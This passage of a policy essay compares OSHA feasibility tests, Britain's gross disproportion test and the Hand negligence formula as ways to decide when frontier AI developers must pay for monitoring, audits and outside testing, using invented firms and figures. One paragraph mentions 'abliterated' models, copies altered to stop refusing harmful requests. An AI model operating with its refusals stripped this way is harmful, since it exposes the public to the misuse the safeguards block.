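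If the developers passed on the whole cost, their prices would rise by 2.2 per cent on average. For comparison, the Research Triangle Institute estimated that the $2.7 billion proposal would force yarn makers to raise prices by 0.22 to 6.25 cents per dollar of sales, and still thought the cotton industry would survive.

Past swings in cost also suggest that the package is feasible, since OSHA tends to treat a cost as feasible when it is no larger than the fluctuations an industry has already come through. If the three developers rented all their compute at market prices, a 30 per cent price rise like the one in early 2026 would cost them 9.5 billion dollars a year, more than eight times the cost of the package. Even if monitoring took 10 per cent of compute spending instead of 3, the package would cost 3.3 billion dollars, or 6.4 per cent of revenue.

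Small would have to pay 62.4 per cent of its revenue and would probably close. This would hardly change the industry's structure as measured by revenue, since Large's share would rise only from 96.0 to 96.2 per cent. The closure would matter more if Small were the only developer with a model about as good as Middle's, because Middle would then lose its closest rival. The regulator might respond by delaying the rule, or by offering an alternative as OSHA did for cadmium. But Small's closure alone would not make the package infeasible, and on these figures the industry could afford the package.

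### Reasons to use this test

An industry-wide standard removes one incentive to neglect safety. Under a firm-specific standard, a developer that has spent all its money on compute can say it can't afford monitoring. The industry-wide standard rules out this excuse because the regulator considers what developers in general could afford.

Firms also find it easier to pay when their competitors have to pay too. In 1970 a Senate committee observed that many employers, particularly smaller ones, could not invest in safety "and survive competitively, unless all are compelled to do so". If Middle alone adopted the package and passed on the cost, its prices would rise by 5.3 per cent while Large's stayed the same. If both had to adopt it, Large's prices would rise by 1.9 per cent, and Middle's disadvantage would shrink to a little over 3 points. It would not disappear, because the package has a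 large fixed cost.

Requiring the same measure of everyone can also encourage suppliers to make it cheaper. The hypothetical company that offered the fixed part of the package for 5 million dollars instead of 60 million would need customers, and small developers have the strongest reason to want a cheap version. If the regulator exempted them, the company might never start. In the cotton case, one study predicted that mills that bought new machines with dust controls might recover some or all of the cost of the controls through faster production. That was a forecast, though, and a regulator should not assume that every safety measure will recover part of its cost.

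### Does the industry's wealth matter too much?

Masur and Posner object in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that this test makes the strictness of a rule depend on how rich the industry is, when it should depend on how much harm the industry does. Suppose a measure costs 100 million dollars a year and prevents 300 million dollars of harm. The cost is 0.2 per cent of the combined revenue of Large, Middle and Small, so the measure would easily pass the first screen in an industry with that revenue. In an industry of ten firms like Small, the cost would be 10 per cent of revenue and the measure might well be infeasible. The measure would prevent the same harm in both cases, but might be required only of the richer industry.

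The first screen can also err by allowing too much. The richer industry could spend up to 521 million dollars a year without exceeding its limit, even on a measure that prevented only 50 million dollars of harm. The requirement of a significant risk would keep OSHA from regulating trivial dangers, but not from issuing a rule that cost several times what it was worth.

Driesen would accept this unless the rule caused widespread shutdowns, because he thinks people with enough to live on are only slightly worse off when they consume less. Losing a job or one's health is much worse, so a sum of money that looks larger than the harm may still be a smaller loss to the people involved.

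This is a good answer when a rule slightly raises the price of something that people can easily do without. It is less convincing for a measure that delays useful work, such as medical research, because the people who lose out may also lose their health. It also does little for the victims of a poor industry. Driesen's reason for sparing such an industry is the damage that closures do. In cotton that damage could have been considerable, since between 126,000 and 200,000 people worked in yarn preparation and manufacturing alone. Small has only 20 million dollars left after paying for compute, enough to employ at most 40 people at 500,000 dollars each. Their jobs matter, but they hardly justify leaving the public exposed to a much larger harm.

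Wealth may have affected OSHA's rules less than Masur and Posner's argument suggests. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* finds that technological feasibility determined the limit in each of OSHA's recent major health rules, including the four the paper studied. Money affected how some industries had to comply with the cadmium rule, but OSHA set the limit at 5 micrograms because it did not think engineering could achieve a lower level.

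In the 2024 expert survey, at least 91 per cent of respondents thought each of the common safety measures was technically feasible. If they are right, technology will seldom limit how strict a rule can be, and the limit will more often be what the industry can afford. Masur and Posner's objection would then have more force for AI than for the rules OSHA has made. Driesen argues more persuasively that a rich industry should pay for strong protection, but Masur and Posner are more persuasive that a poor one should not be excused when its products do serious harm.

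### Differences between AI and the older industries

The test works best when an industry has many firms and can lose a few of them. McGowan describes a car emissions case in which the judges thought any of the three major American manufacturers was probably important enough to get the standard relaxed if it failed to comply. By then its rivals might have fitted devices that made their cars less efficient to run, so the firm that had done nothing would have an advantage. The judges therefore wanted assurance that all the major manufacturers could meet the standard before it took effect.

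Large would be in an even stronger position than those manufacturers. It has 96 per cent of the industry's revenue, so a rule that closed Large would close nearly all of the industry. If Large failed to prepare, the regulator might have to relax the rule, and Middle would have wasted its money. The industry-wide standard would then favour the firm that needed it least. The regulator could reduce this risk by examining Large's systems and accounts before the deadline and publishing what it found. Large would then struggle to claim that it had been unable to comply.

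Cotton mills also had some protection from foreign competition. The Research Triangle Institute found that trade agreements restricted textile imports enough to reduce the effect of small price differences. AI developers have less protection, because customers can download an open-weight model from another country. American developers might therefore lose more business from a 2.2 per cent price rise than a mill would have, unless the rule also applied to foreign models sold or hosted in America.

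OSHA's second screen makes little sense for a developer that runs at a loss and relies on investors. If the developer has no profit, any cost exceeds the threshold of 10 per cent of profits, even though the developer may have billions of dollars in the bank. Comparing the cost with the developer's planned spending is more useful. The package would add 3.6 per cent to the three developers' compute spending, for example. But nobody has established what percentage would make investors withdraw, so a regulator could not just switch from profits to spending and keep the 10 per cent threshold. It is also hard to say whether a rule threatens an industry's long-term profitability if the industry has yet to make a profit.

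Costs in AI can also change faster than OSHA makes rules. OSHA proposed the cotton limit in December 1976 and issued the final rule in June 1978, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in June 1981. The chromium limit OSHA adopted in 1971 lasted until 2006. If developers halved the compute needed for monitoring, the package's cost would fall from 2.2 to 1.3 per cent of the industry's revenue, and a second halving would take it to 0.8 per cent, below the first screen. That could happen before litigation over the original estimate ended. An AI rule would need a way to update its figures without repeating the whole procedure.

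The people at risk are different too. Mill workers needed protection from the dust, but they also needed the mill to stay open, which is why McGowan doubted that Congress would protect them by closing it. Someone whose hospital loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may have no connection with the developer and lose nothing if the developer closes. AI's users and the people who benefit from their work do have an interest in the industry's survival, but they are often not the people who bear the risk. The American courts' reason for not requiring measures that would ruin an industry is therefore weaker when the victims are outsiders.

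## Weighing cost against risk without regard to the firm's means

If an AI system may injure people who have no stake in its developer's survival, a regulator can reasonably ignore the wealth of the developer and the industry and ask only whether a measure prevents enough harm to justify its cost. The cotton dust ruling kept OSHA from relying on that comparison because of the wording of OSHA's statute, but British safety law and American negligence law both use it. They differ mainly in how far the cost may exceed the benefit before a firm can omit the measure.

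### Edwards and gross disproportion

Joseph Edwards, a timberman, was walking along an underground road at Marine Colliery when part of the side fell on him and killed him. The side was hard clay without timber supports, and it hid a slippery fault. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. According to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner who had failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable".

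In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected the National Coal Board's argument that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The Board had to support only the roads that needed support, and it had never compared the risk in this road with the cost of removing that risk.

Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" a measure requires, in money, time or trouble, before any accident happens. The owner may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A cost slightly above the benefit therefore does not justify leaving it out. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats the test as deliberately biased towards safety.

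HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the bias as a number, the disproportion factor. A firm must take the measure unless:

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The factor starts somewhere above 1 and rises with the risk. HSE has no formula for it and acknowledges that no authoritative case has settled whether it should rise at all. HSE also wants the judgment to reflect how many people a single accident could kill, because society is more averse to one accident that kills 10 people than to 10 accidents that kill one each. On that view, an AI measure that prevents a rare catastrophe should get a higher factor than one that prevents the same expected harm in many small frauds.

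### Why the firm's accounts do not count

HSE tells its inspectors that a firm's ability to afford a measure "is not a legitimate factor" in assessing the cost. They must also ignore the firm's size and financial position, because HSE has to give firms a level playing field. This is HSE's own reading of the law. The passages it quotes from the Edwards judgments do not mention wealth, and it accepts that the courts make the final decision.

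The invented developers from earlier sections illustrate the reason. If Middle had to buy the package of monitoring, outside tests and audits and Small did not, some of Middle's customers might move to Small to avoid the higher prices, and the risk would move with them to a developer with fewer precautions. But applying the same rule to every developer doesn't make the burden equal, because the fixed cost would still be far harder for Small to bear than for Large. HSE's rule also leaves out the damage to competition if Small closes, which OSHA does consider.

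Under the HSE checklist, a firm may count what a measure costs it, including training, maintenance and lost production, but must subtract any savings and leave out costs that fall on other people. If a filter blocks harmless questions from chemists, the developer could count the sales it loses but not the chemists' wasted time. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* would include lost usefulness to the public. That approach captures more of the filter's cost to society, but HSE's is easier to check against a company's books.

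The checklist also limits what a firm can count as the cost of delay. If a plant's life depends on how long it operates, a shutdown only postpones production, so the firm can count little more than interest on the postponed income. If a six-week delay postponed 30 million dollars of Middle's profit, the interest at 5 per cent a year would be about 170,000 dollars. A developer could usually argue, with good reason, that it would lose more than the interest. Newer models make an old one less valuable however little it has been used, so the developer can seldom make up for weeks lost at the start of a model's life by operating it for longer.

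HSE makes one concession to the nature of a business. If a firm could not achieve the "very essence" of its business without a particular design, HSE could not reject the design, because that would stop the business. It would instead ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most firms have several ways of achieving their purpose. Cedar, which publishes its model for anyone to download, might say that publication is the essence of its business. A regulator could answer that Cedar's business is supplying a model, which it could do from computers it controls.

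### A limit for a chemical plant

The checklist works through an example. A chemical process has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of exploding, and the plant will last 25 years, so the chance of an explosion in its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000. HSE multiplies the value of preventing each kind of casualty by the number of casualties and by that chance:

| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing one (2003) | Expected benefit over 25 years |
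|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Removing the risk completely is therefore worth £9,283. HSE thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. The limit would be the same for a multinational and for a family firm close to bankruptcy.

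The limit is only £93,000 for an explosion that would kill 20 people because the explosion is very unlikely. If its yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about £930,000. The values of preventing casualties date from 2003, so anyone using the method now would need current ones. The example also leaves out discounting, which would give future sums less weight. HSE allows firms to discount health benefits by at most 1.5 per cent a year but makes them discount costs by at least 3.5 per cent (also 2003 figures). At those rates, a benefit 25 years away keeps 69 per cent of its value and a cost only 42 per cent, which again favours safety.

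### Good practice in place of arithmetic

Inspectors rarely need such calculations. Most of their judgments compare what a firm does with relevant good practice, which HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines as standards for controlling risk that the regulator recognises as satisfying the law. These include approved codes, official guidance, technical standards, and sometimes unwritten practice if it is well defined and established. Before recognising a standard, HSE must be satisfied that the standard takes account of the risk, the cost and what is technically possible. It also prefers standards that remove a hazard or control it by engineering over those that rely on people following procedures.

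Good practice is the minimum, and a firm can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it unless it proves that its alternative is at least as effective. If an AI regulator recognised the package as good practice, Small could not refuse it by arguing that, in its own case, the benefits fell a little short of the costs. The regulator would have already weighed costs against benefits when it recognised the package, so at that stage it should consider small developers' figures as well as the leaders'.

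HSE warns that a practice may not reduce risks enough even if every firm follows it, and that new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. If all five leading AI developers tested their models for two days before release, that would show only what they had chosen to do. Nobody outside the industry would have checked whether a third day was worth its cost. California's phrase "industry-consensus best practices" can mislead a British reader, because HSE uses "best practice" for a standard above the legal minimum.

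When an accident could harm many people at once, following good practice may not be enough. The firm then has to look for further measures and take those that are reasonably practicable. If several options are reasonably practicable, HSE requires the one that leaves the least risk, and it will not accept a weaker one merely because it is much cheaper.

HSE asks less of existing plants than of new ones, partly because adding a measure later can cost more than designing it in. The same concession would be too generous to an AI developer that had published its model's weights, because a developer could make every later safeguard impracticable by releasing its model quickly.

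### The dispute over "gross"

Not all British judges accept that the disproportion must be gross. The UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) concerned hearing loss among knitting workers. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* reports that, after that decision, the law requires a disproportion between the risk and the precautions, but not a gross one. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes a passage from the case that calls the stricter test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

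In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, recommended replacing the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, argues that regulators often make costly decisions that are out of proportion to the risk, and that the government, not each regulator, should define how much risk is tolerable. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed to the taskforce a nearly identical test. According to Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025), the Prime Minister accepted all the recommendations and promised legislation where needed. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* quotes the Treasury as expecting to complete the reforms by the end of 2027.

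Fingleton says he does not intend to weaken nuclear safety, and excessive precautions can cause harm if they delay clean electricity. But removing the word "gross" would lower the amount a firm must spend whenever the factor now exceeds 1. Legislators who want the gross disproportion principle for frontier AI, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends, would do better to write it into their own law than to refer to British law, which may soon drop it.

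### Negligence in American courts

American negligence law has a similar comparison without the bias. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a New York pier with a cargo of flour. Its attendant had left the evening before. Workers from a tug adjusted its mooring lines carelessly, and it drifted away with five other barges, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

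Her owner wanted full compensation, so a federal appeals court had to decide whether leaving her unattended was also careless. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if she does (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if:

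*B* < *P* × *L*

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Otherwise a guard who would prevent one accident in ten would get credit for preventing all ten.

Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, which raised the risk, but also that a barge must not be its attendant's "prison". The burden therefore included a worker's freedom as well as the owner's money. He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours and so had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

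Hand left open whether custom might settle whether an attendant had to stay at night. He had already explained why custom cannot always decide in the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast a warning, but the tugs' radio sets, which belonged to the masters, were not working. Four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater. A reliable set cost little, yet only one line supplied them to its tugs.

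Hand held the tugs liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what prudence requires. His remark went further than the case needed, because he also found no custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not, and he thought the owners who did were right. An AI developer should therefore take a competitor's safeguard seriously, particularly a cheap one, even if most of the industry has not adopted it.

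Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply this reasoning to frontier AI. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the American standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and not just common practice. They describe going without a radio as common practice in 1932, which slightly simplifies Hand's own account. Their argument still holds, but it gives standards only potential weight. A claimant could cite the framework as evidence of what a careful developer does, and the developer could still try to show that a particular step would have cost more than it was worth.

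Much of the harm in the running examples comes from criminals who misuse a model. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate, and suggest the same principle for AI companies. If courts adopted it, the harm in *P* × *L* would include foreseeable misuse, and the benefit of monitoring would be much larger.

### Should a defendant's wealth matter?

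The Hand formula has no term for wealth. If outside testing costs $10 million, the burden, *B*, is the same for Alder and Cedar. Cedar's tests would prevent $30 million in harm, so Cedar would be negligent to skip them even though it could not pay for them.

Driesen's point that the same sum is a heavier burden on a poorer consumer is hard to extend to firms, because a firm has no welfare of its own and its revenue is a poor guide to its owners' wealth. Cedar's investors could be billionaires, while Alder's shareholders might include ordinary workers saving for retirement. Someone harmed by a model also loses just as much whichever firm released it. Keating's objection to trading one person's savings for another's injury is especially strong if the savings go to the firm that created the danger.

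Counting wealth would also raise the duties of rich firms. If a court made Alder buy the tests because it could afford them, Alder would spend 10 million dollars to prevent 4 million dollars of harm. The British test might reach the same result, but only if the risk were serious enough to justify a disproportion factor of 2.5. Birch, which has a tenth of Alder's revenue, would have to buy the tests only if the risk justified a factor of 5.

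### Three developers under both tests

Suppose that Large, Middle and Small each have some chance every year of causing a loss of 100 billion dollars, and that the package reduces that chance by 0.5 percentage points for Large, 0.1 for Middle and 0.05 for Small. The benefit is that reduction multiplied by the loss:

| Developer | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Cost / benefit | Hand formula | Disproportion factor of 2 |
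|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $960 million | $500 million | 1.92 | Not required | Required |
| Middle | $105 million | $100 million | 1.05 | Not required | Required |
| Small | $62.4 million | $50 million | 1.25 | Not required | Required |

The Hand formula excuses all three firms, and a factor of 2 excuses none, not even Small, which cannot pay. With a factor of 1.5, the regulator would excuse Large, the firm best able to pay, and still require Small to adopt the package. HSE would probably use a higher factor for Large because Large poses the greater risk. A regulator could properly give Small a factor below 1.25 because it poses less risk, but not because it lacks money.

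The result also depends on how the regulator divides the package. Monitoring makes up 900 million dollars of Large's cost. Suppose Large could monitor only the riskiest third of its use for 300 million and get four-fifths of the benefit. The narrower package would cost 360 million dollars and prevent 400 million of harm, so even the Hand formula would require it. Monitoring the rest would cost another 600 million to prevent 100 million of harm, and a court that considered this step separately would not require it.

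HSE's method would give a different answer here. It compares each option with the present situation and requires the one that leaves the least risk, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The full package costs 1.92 times its benefit, so it would pass if the limit were a factor of 2, even though its last part costs six times its benefit. A regulator that adopts the British approach for AI should therefore check what each large addition achieves, because a very good first step could otherwise justify a wasteful second one.

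### When nobody agrees on the probability

All these results depend on estimates of how far the package reduces the risk, and experts could easily disagree about them by a factor of three. The ratios would then be:

| Developer | Benefit a third as large | Benefit as estimated | Benefit three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5.76 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| Middle | 3.15 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Small | 3.74 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

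Neither test would require any of the three developers to adopt the package on the lowest estimates of the probability of a loss, but both tests would require all three to adopt it on the highest. Different estimates of the size of the loss would have the same effect, because the formula multiplies the loss by its probability. Developers and their critics could therefore agree on what the package costs and still disagree about whether it is required.

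HSE faces this problem too, because major industrial accidents are also rare. It warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless a firm has already used the extreme value, HSE does not find the case against a measure compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor. With a disproportion factor of 2 and uncertainty of three, a developer would need a ratio above 6. Even if Large's best estimate were the low one, its ratio of 5.76 would not be enough.

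This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which usually knows most about its own model. But if the estimates were uncertain by a factor of 100, a developer would need a ratio above 200, and the test would exclude almost no measure that engineers could carry out. American law tends to put the burden on the claimant, who normally has to prove negligence. A claimant who could not show that the package would have reduced the risk enough would lose, even if the evidence on both sides was poor.

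A regulator can narrow the dispute by finding the threshold at which the estimate would change the decision. Under the Hand formula, the package is worth its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of the loss by more than 0.96 percentage points for Large, 0.105 for Middle and 0.062 for Small. With a factor of 2, those figures halve. Experts then need to judge only whether the true reduction is probably above or below the threshold, which is easier than agreeing on a number.

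For Large, the threshold would be 0.48 percentage points and the estimate is 0.5, too close for anyone to claim to tell them apart. When the stakes are this high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. An AI regulator could do the same by checking whether the monitoring catches realistic attacks in trials and whether staff can stop a dangerous task in time. These trials can't supply the missing probability, but Large would find it harder to dismiss a safeguard that had repeatedly worked on its own systems.

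## When a developer says it cannot afford the measure

The industry-wide standard and the British test with a disproportion factor of 2 would both require Small to buy the package of monitoring, outside tests and audits. The package would cost 62.4 million dollars a year, and Small has only 20 million left after paying for compute, so its managers will presumably tell the regulator that they cannot comply. A regulator that relaxes the duty for that reason is applying a firm-specific standard, and judges have disagreed about when the law allows this.

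### An employer's plea in workplace law

In September 1975 a government inspector measured the noise around a blacksmith who was grinding steel rings for hatch openings at the Sun Ship yard in Chester, Pennsylvania. The blacksmith's exposure over the shift was nearly one and a half times the permitted limit. The rules required employers to use "feasible" engineering or administrative controls against excessive noise. An expert for the Secretary of Labor proposed a muffler for the grinder and a wooden workbench with clamps, at a total cost of about $2,500.

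Sun Ship replied that the Secretary had not estimated indirect costs, such as slower work. It relied on a 1976 ruling in which the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, had weighed the costs of noise controls against their benefits. In *Sun Ship, Inc* (1982), the Commission abandoned that test because of the cotton dust ruling. It held that controls are generally infeasible if their cost would "seriously jeopardize" the cited employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness. This moved the comparison from an industry's finances to one firm's. Sun Ship had sales of more than 100 million dollars a year, so it could not plausibly claim that 2,500 dollars endangered it.

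In this case the Secretary had to prove that the employer could afford the controls, so infeasibility was not strictly a defence. One commissioner, Cleary, thought the Secretary could start by showing that the company's yearly cash flow or profits were much larger than the yearly cost. The employer could then point to further costs, strong competition or difficulty in raising capital, or show that it could afford the controls in one place but not throughout the plant. If a developer could not make that last argument, a regulator could prove that Small could afford the audit, the tests and the monitoring separately without ever showing that it could afford all three together.

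Small would probably succeed under this test, since the package costs more than three times what it has left. But the commissioners said they would consider giving an employer more time before finding a control infeasible. Extra time helps most with equipment that a firm buys once. Small's costs recur every year, so extra time would help only if it grew or found a cheaper supplier. If it kept spending 80 per cent of its revenue on compute, it would need revenue of about 340 million dollars to cover the package, with nothing left for staff.

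An employer also loses this defense if it cannot afford the controls because it has lagged behind its industry in protecting workers. The commissioners took this exception from McGowan's asbestos ruling. If Small had skipped monitoring for years while similar developers paid for it, a regulator could hold Small to the full duty even if complying ruined it.

Chairman Rowland dissented because he thought that every noise case would become a small rule-making, with too little evidence to do it well, and that enforcement would be arbitrary and unequal. Commission members had taken four different views of "feasible" in about six years, which gave him some support. The majority answered that tribunals exist to apply general terms to particular facts. A month before the decision, a federal appeals court had upheld the older cost-benefit reading of the same noise rule, so *Sun Ship* is better used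 as an example of a firm-specific standard than as settled law.

### Variances in water law

A variance is official permission for one firm to meet a weaker requirement or a later deadline than the general one. Under American water law, regulators consider whether the applicant can afford to comply for one kind of variance but not for another.

The Federal Water Pollution Control Act set two rounds of limits for industrial plants. The first, due in 1977, reflected the best practicable technology. The second, due by 1987, reflected the best technology that an industry could economically achieve. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed a variance from the 1977 limits if a plant's circumstances were "fundamentally different" from those the agency had considered. A plant could qualify by showing that compliance would cost it several times as much as it cost the plants the EPA had studied,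 but not by showing that it lacked the money to comply.

Coal and crushed-stone producers sued, and an appeals court ordered EPA to consider what each owner could afford. In *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part sided with EPA. Justice Byron White reasoned that EPA had already judged the pollution reduction worth its cost, and that this judgment didn't change because the costs "happened to fall on one particular operator" rather than a richer one. Congress had also expected the worst performers to improve or stop production, and a variance based on inability to pay would have let them keep the practices EPA had rejected.

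Congress passed the law knowing of a government estimate that the first limits would close 200 to 300 plants. Senator Nelson warned that powerful interests would use hardship variances to win so many exemptions that the standards would become meaningless. Instead of variances, Congress offered small businesses cheap loans. It also told EPA to investigate claims that the limits were forcing a plant to close, because some members suspected companies of blaming the rules for changes they would have made anyway. EPA could publish its findings, but the provision did not let it relax a limit.

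Small would not get a variance from a regulator that followed this approach. It would pay the same fixed cost and the same share of its compute spending as Large, so the regulator already considered its costs when writing the rule. A developer whose unusual design made monitoring ten times as expensive would have a better claim. EPA could also use the variance to set a stricter limit for an unusual plant. A regulator with that power could require Cedar, which cannot monitor its model after publishing it, to test more thoroughly beforehand.

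For the 1987 limits, Congress did let regulators consider what the owner could afford. Under section 301(c), an owner can get a variance by showing that the weaker requirement is "the maximum use of technology within the economic capability of the owner or operator" and will bring further progress towards ending the pollution. The plant must already meet the 1977 limits, and an owner who can afford the best technology gets no variance. The U.S. Department of Justice (1984) argued in a brief that the "fundamentally different" variance applied to the stricter limits as well, in which case an owner could have more than one ground for relief.

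This arrangement would suit AI quite well. Every developer would have to meet a minimum regardless of its means, perhaps outside testing before release and protection of the weights against theft. Above that minimum, a poor developer would have to do as much as it could afford. Small might run monitoring for part of the day, or only on its riskiest functions, whereas a plain exemption would let it skip monitoring entirely.

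### A landowner's means

British safety inspectors must ignore what a firm can afford, but judges have taken a landowner's means into account in part of the law on harm between neighbours. In February 1961 lightning set fire to a 100-foot redgum tree on Alan Goldman's land in Western Australia. He cleared the ground around it and sprayed the area with water until the tree was felled. He then let the fire burn out, although he could have put it out with water within a day. On March 1 the wind rose, and the fire spread to his neighbours' properties.

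In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council held Goldman liable for a fire that spread from his land. The judges said that an occupier must act against a hazard he knows about and can remove, even if he did not create it. But if he is poor, or the hazard is very large compared with his resources, they thought it unjust to demand "an excessive expenditure of money" from him, so the law should require only what is reasonable in his "individual circumstances". This did not help Goldman, because putting out the fire with water was within his means.

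In *Leakey and Others v. National Trust* (1979), earth kept falling from a natural mound onto neighbouring land. The main issue for the Court of Appeal was whether *Goldman* also stated the law of England. The House of Lords later cited the two cases together when it described the modern law of nuisance. But the allowance for means has limits. Estates Gazette reported a later dispute over the cost of repairing a roof above property with different owners. The court split the bill equally and refused to adjust it for what each side could afford.

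The judges in *Goldman* justified their leniency by saying that the occupier had the hazard "thrust upon him through no seeking or fault of his own". Few AI developers can use that reason. Small, for example, chose to train its model and sells access to it. The comparison works better for a small hosting company that finds a stranger's dangerous model on its servers. It did not seek the hazard, and a judge could reasonably ask less of it than of a large host. But deleting the file costs almost nothing, so the company would be in Goldman's position if it left the file there.

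### Reasons to hear the plea

The duty to buy a safety package is usually conditional. Small needs the package only if it offers the model, so even if it cannot pay 62.4 million dollars, it can comply by not offering the model. The duty is therefore consistent with the principle, which philosophers often hold, that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The usual objection to counting closure as a feasible measure is also weaker for a single firm, which can often drop one product and keep the rest of its business.

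Competition makes the plea stronger. If Small closed, Middle would lose its closest rival, and customers might pay more for a worse service. A developer under pressure from rivals may also care about safety as much as its critics do. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes this "rushed reasonable developer" from one that puts much less weight on the risk. The post argues that if further progress brings diminishing returns, the reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, though advances leak between companies and weaken this effect.

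On that argument, a regulator might let a well-meaning Small grow before it has to pay in full. But the two kinds of developer are hard to tell apart, because both release models with few precautions and say that competition leaves them no choice, so Small's past spending is better evidence of which kind it is than its explanation.

Small and open developers also make research easier, because anyone can study a model whose weights are public. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, supporters of open-weight models say that security researchers learn from "abliterated" versions, which are copies altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, found this plausible but told the site that the possible harm outweighs the benefit. The research argument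 also doesn't justify a full exemption, because if Small's model is useful to researchers but dangerous to release publicly, Small could give selected researchers access and keep the weights private.

### Reasons to refuse it

If the regulator lets a developer that is short of money save some by leaving people at greater risk, the people harmed by its model are more or less subsidising the developer without having agreed to.

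Firms could also split up to look poor. Suppose Middle divided itself into 20 companies, each with revenue of 100 million dollars and compute spending of 75 million. The package would cost each company 62.25 million, and all 20 could make nearly the same plea as Small. Together they would serve Middle's customers with Middle's models, but none would pay for the package that Middle could afford. Counting the revenue of affiliated companies, as California does, deals with the obvious cases, but it does not help if the 20 companies have separate owners.

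A firm can look poor without restructuring if it has already committed its money to compute. If the regulator considered only the money left over, developers would have a reason to sign long contracts for chips before an inspection.

### Damages that victims cannot collect

A developer that is too poor to pay for safety is usually too poor to pay damages, so a regulator that excuses it from a measure cannot count on later lawsuits to compensate victims. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the full amount it owes. Friedman (2025) notes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that victims then go without compensation, and that the firm has too little financial reason to prevent the harm, since it can lose no more than it has.

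Take the possible loss of 100 billion dollars from the last section, with the same estimates of how far the package reduces its probability. Suppose that each developer could pay damages equal to one year's revenue before it went bankrupt, and that a court would always hold it liable:

| Developer | Most it could pay | Victims recover, per dollar lost | Yearly cost of package | Expected harm prevented each year | Expected damages the developer avoids each year |
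|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $50 billion | 50 cents | $960 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Middle | $2 billion | 2 cents | $105 million | $100 million | $2 million |
| Small | $100 million | 0.1 cents | $62.4 million | $50 million | $50,000 |

The package would prevent 50 million dollars of expected harm a year at Small but save Small only 50,000 dollars in damages. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore give Small's managers very little reason to buy precautions, though they might still do so to protect their reputation or because they care about the victims.

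Large has the same problem to a lesser degree, since it could pay only half of the loss. Friedman's examples of large catastrophes are Hurricane Katrina, which caused about 125 billion dollars of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion. After a loss of 16 trillion dollars, even Large could pay victims only about 0.3 cents per dollar of loss. Lawsuits therefore cannot replace precautions at any of the three developers, and they are least useful against the developer that can most credibly say it is poor.

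Compulsory insurance would charge Small for more of the risk it creates. If Small had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing the 100-billion-dollar loss, an insurer covering the whole loss would have to charge at least 100 million dollars a year, which is all of Small's revenue. The package would halve that chance, but Small still could not pay for both the package and the insurance. This does not prove that Small should close, because customers may value the model at more than they pay for it, but it suggests that the regulator should ask whether the product is worth its danger before asking how to keep the firm in business.

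### Checking what the firm could do

Under section 301(c), the owner has to show what it can afford, whereas in *Sun Ship* the Secretary had to prove it. The water-law approach suits AI better because a private start-up may publish no accounts. Cleary expected the Secretary to get figures from the reports that corporations have to file or through disclosure in the case. An AI developer that asks for relief should instead supply its own accounts and those of any parent or affiliate. Cleary's comparison used cash flow or profits over a representative period, and a single bad year is weak evidence.

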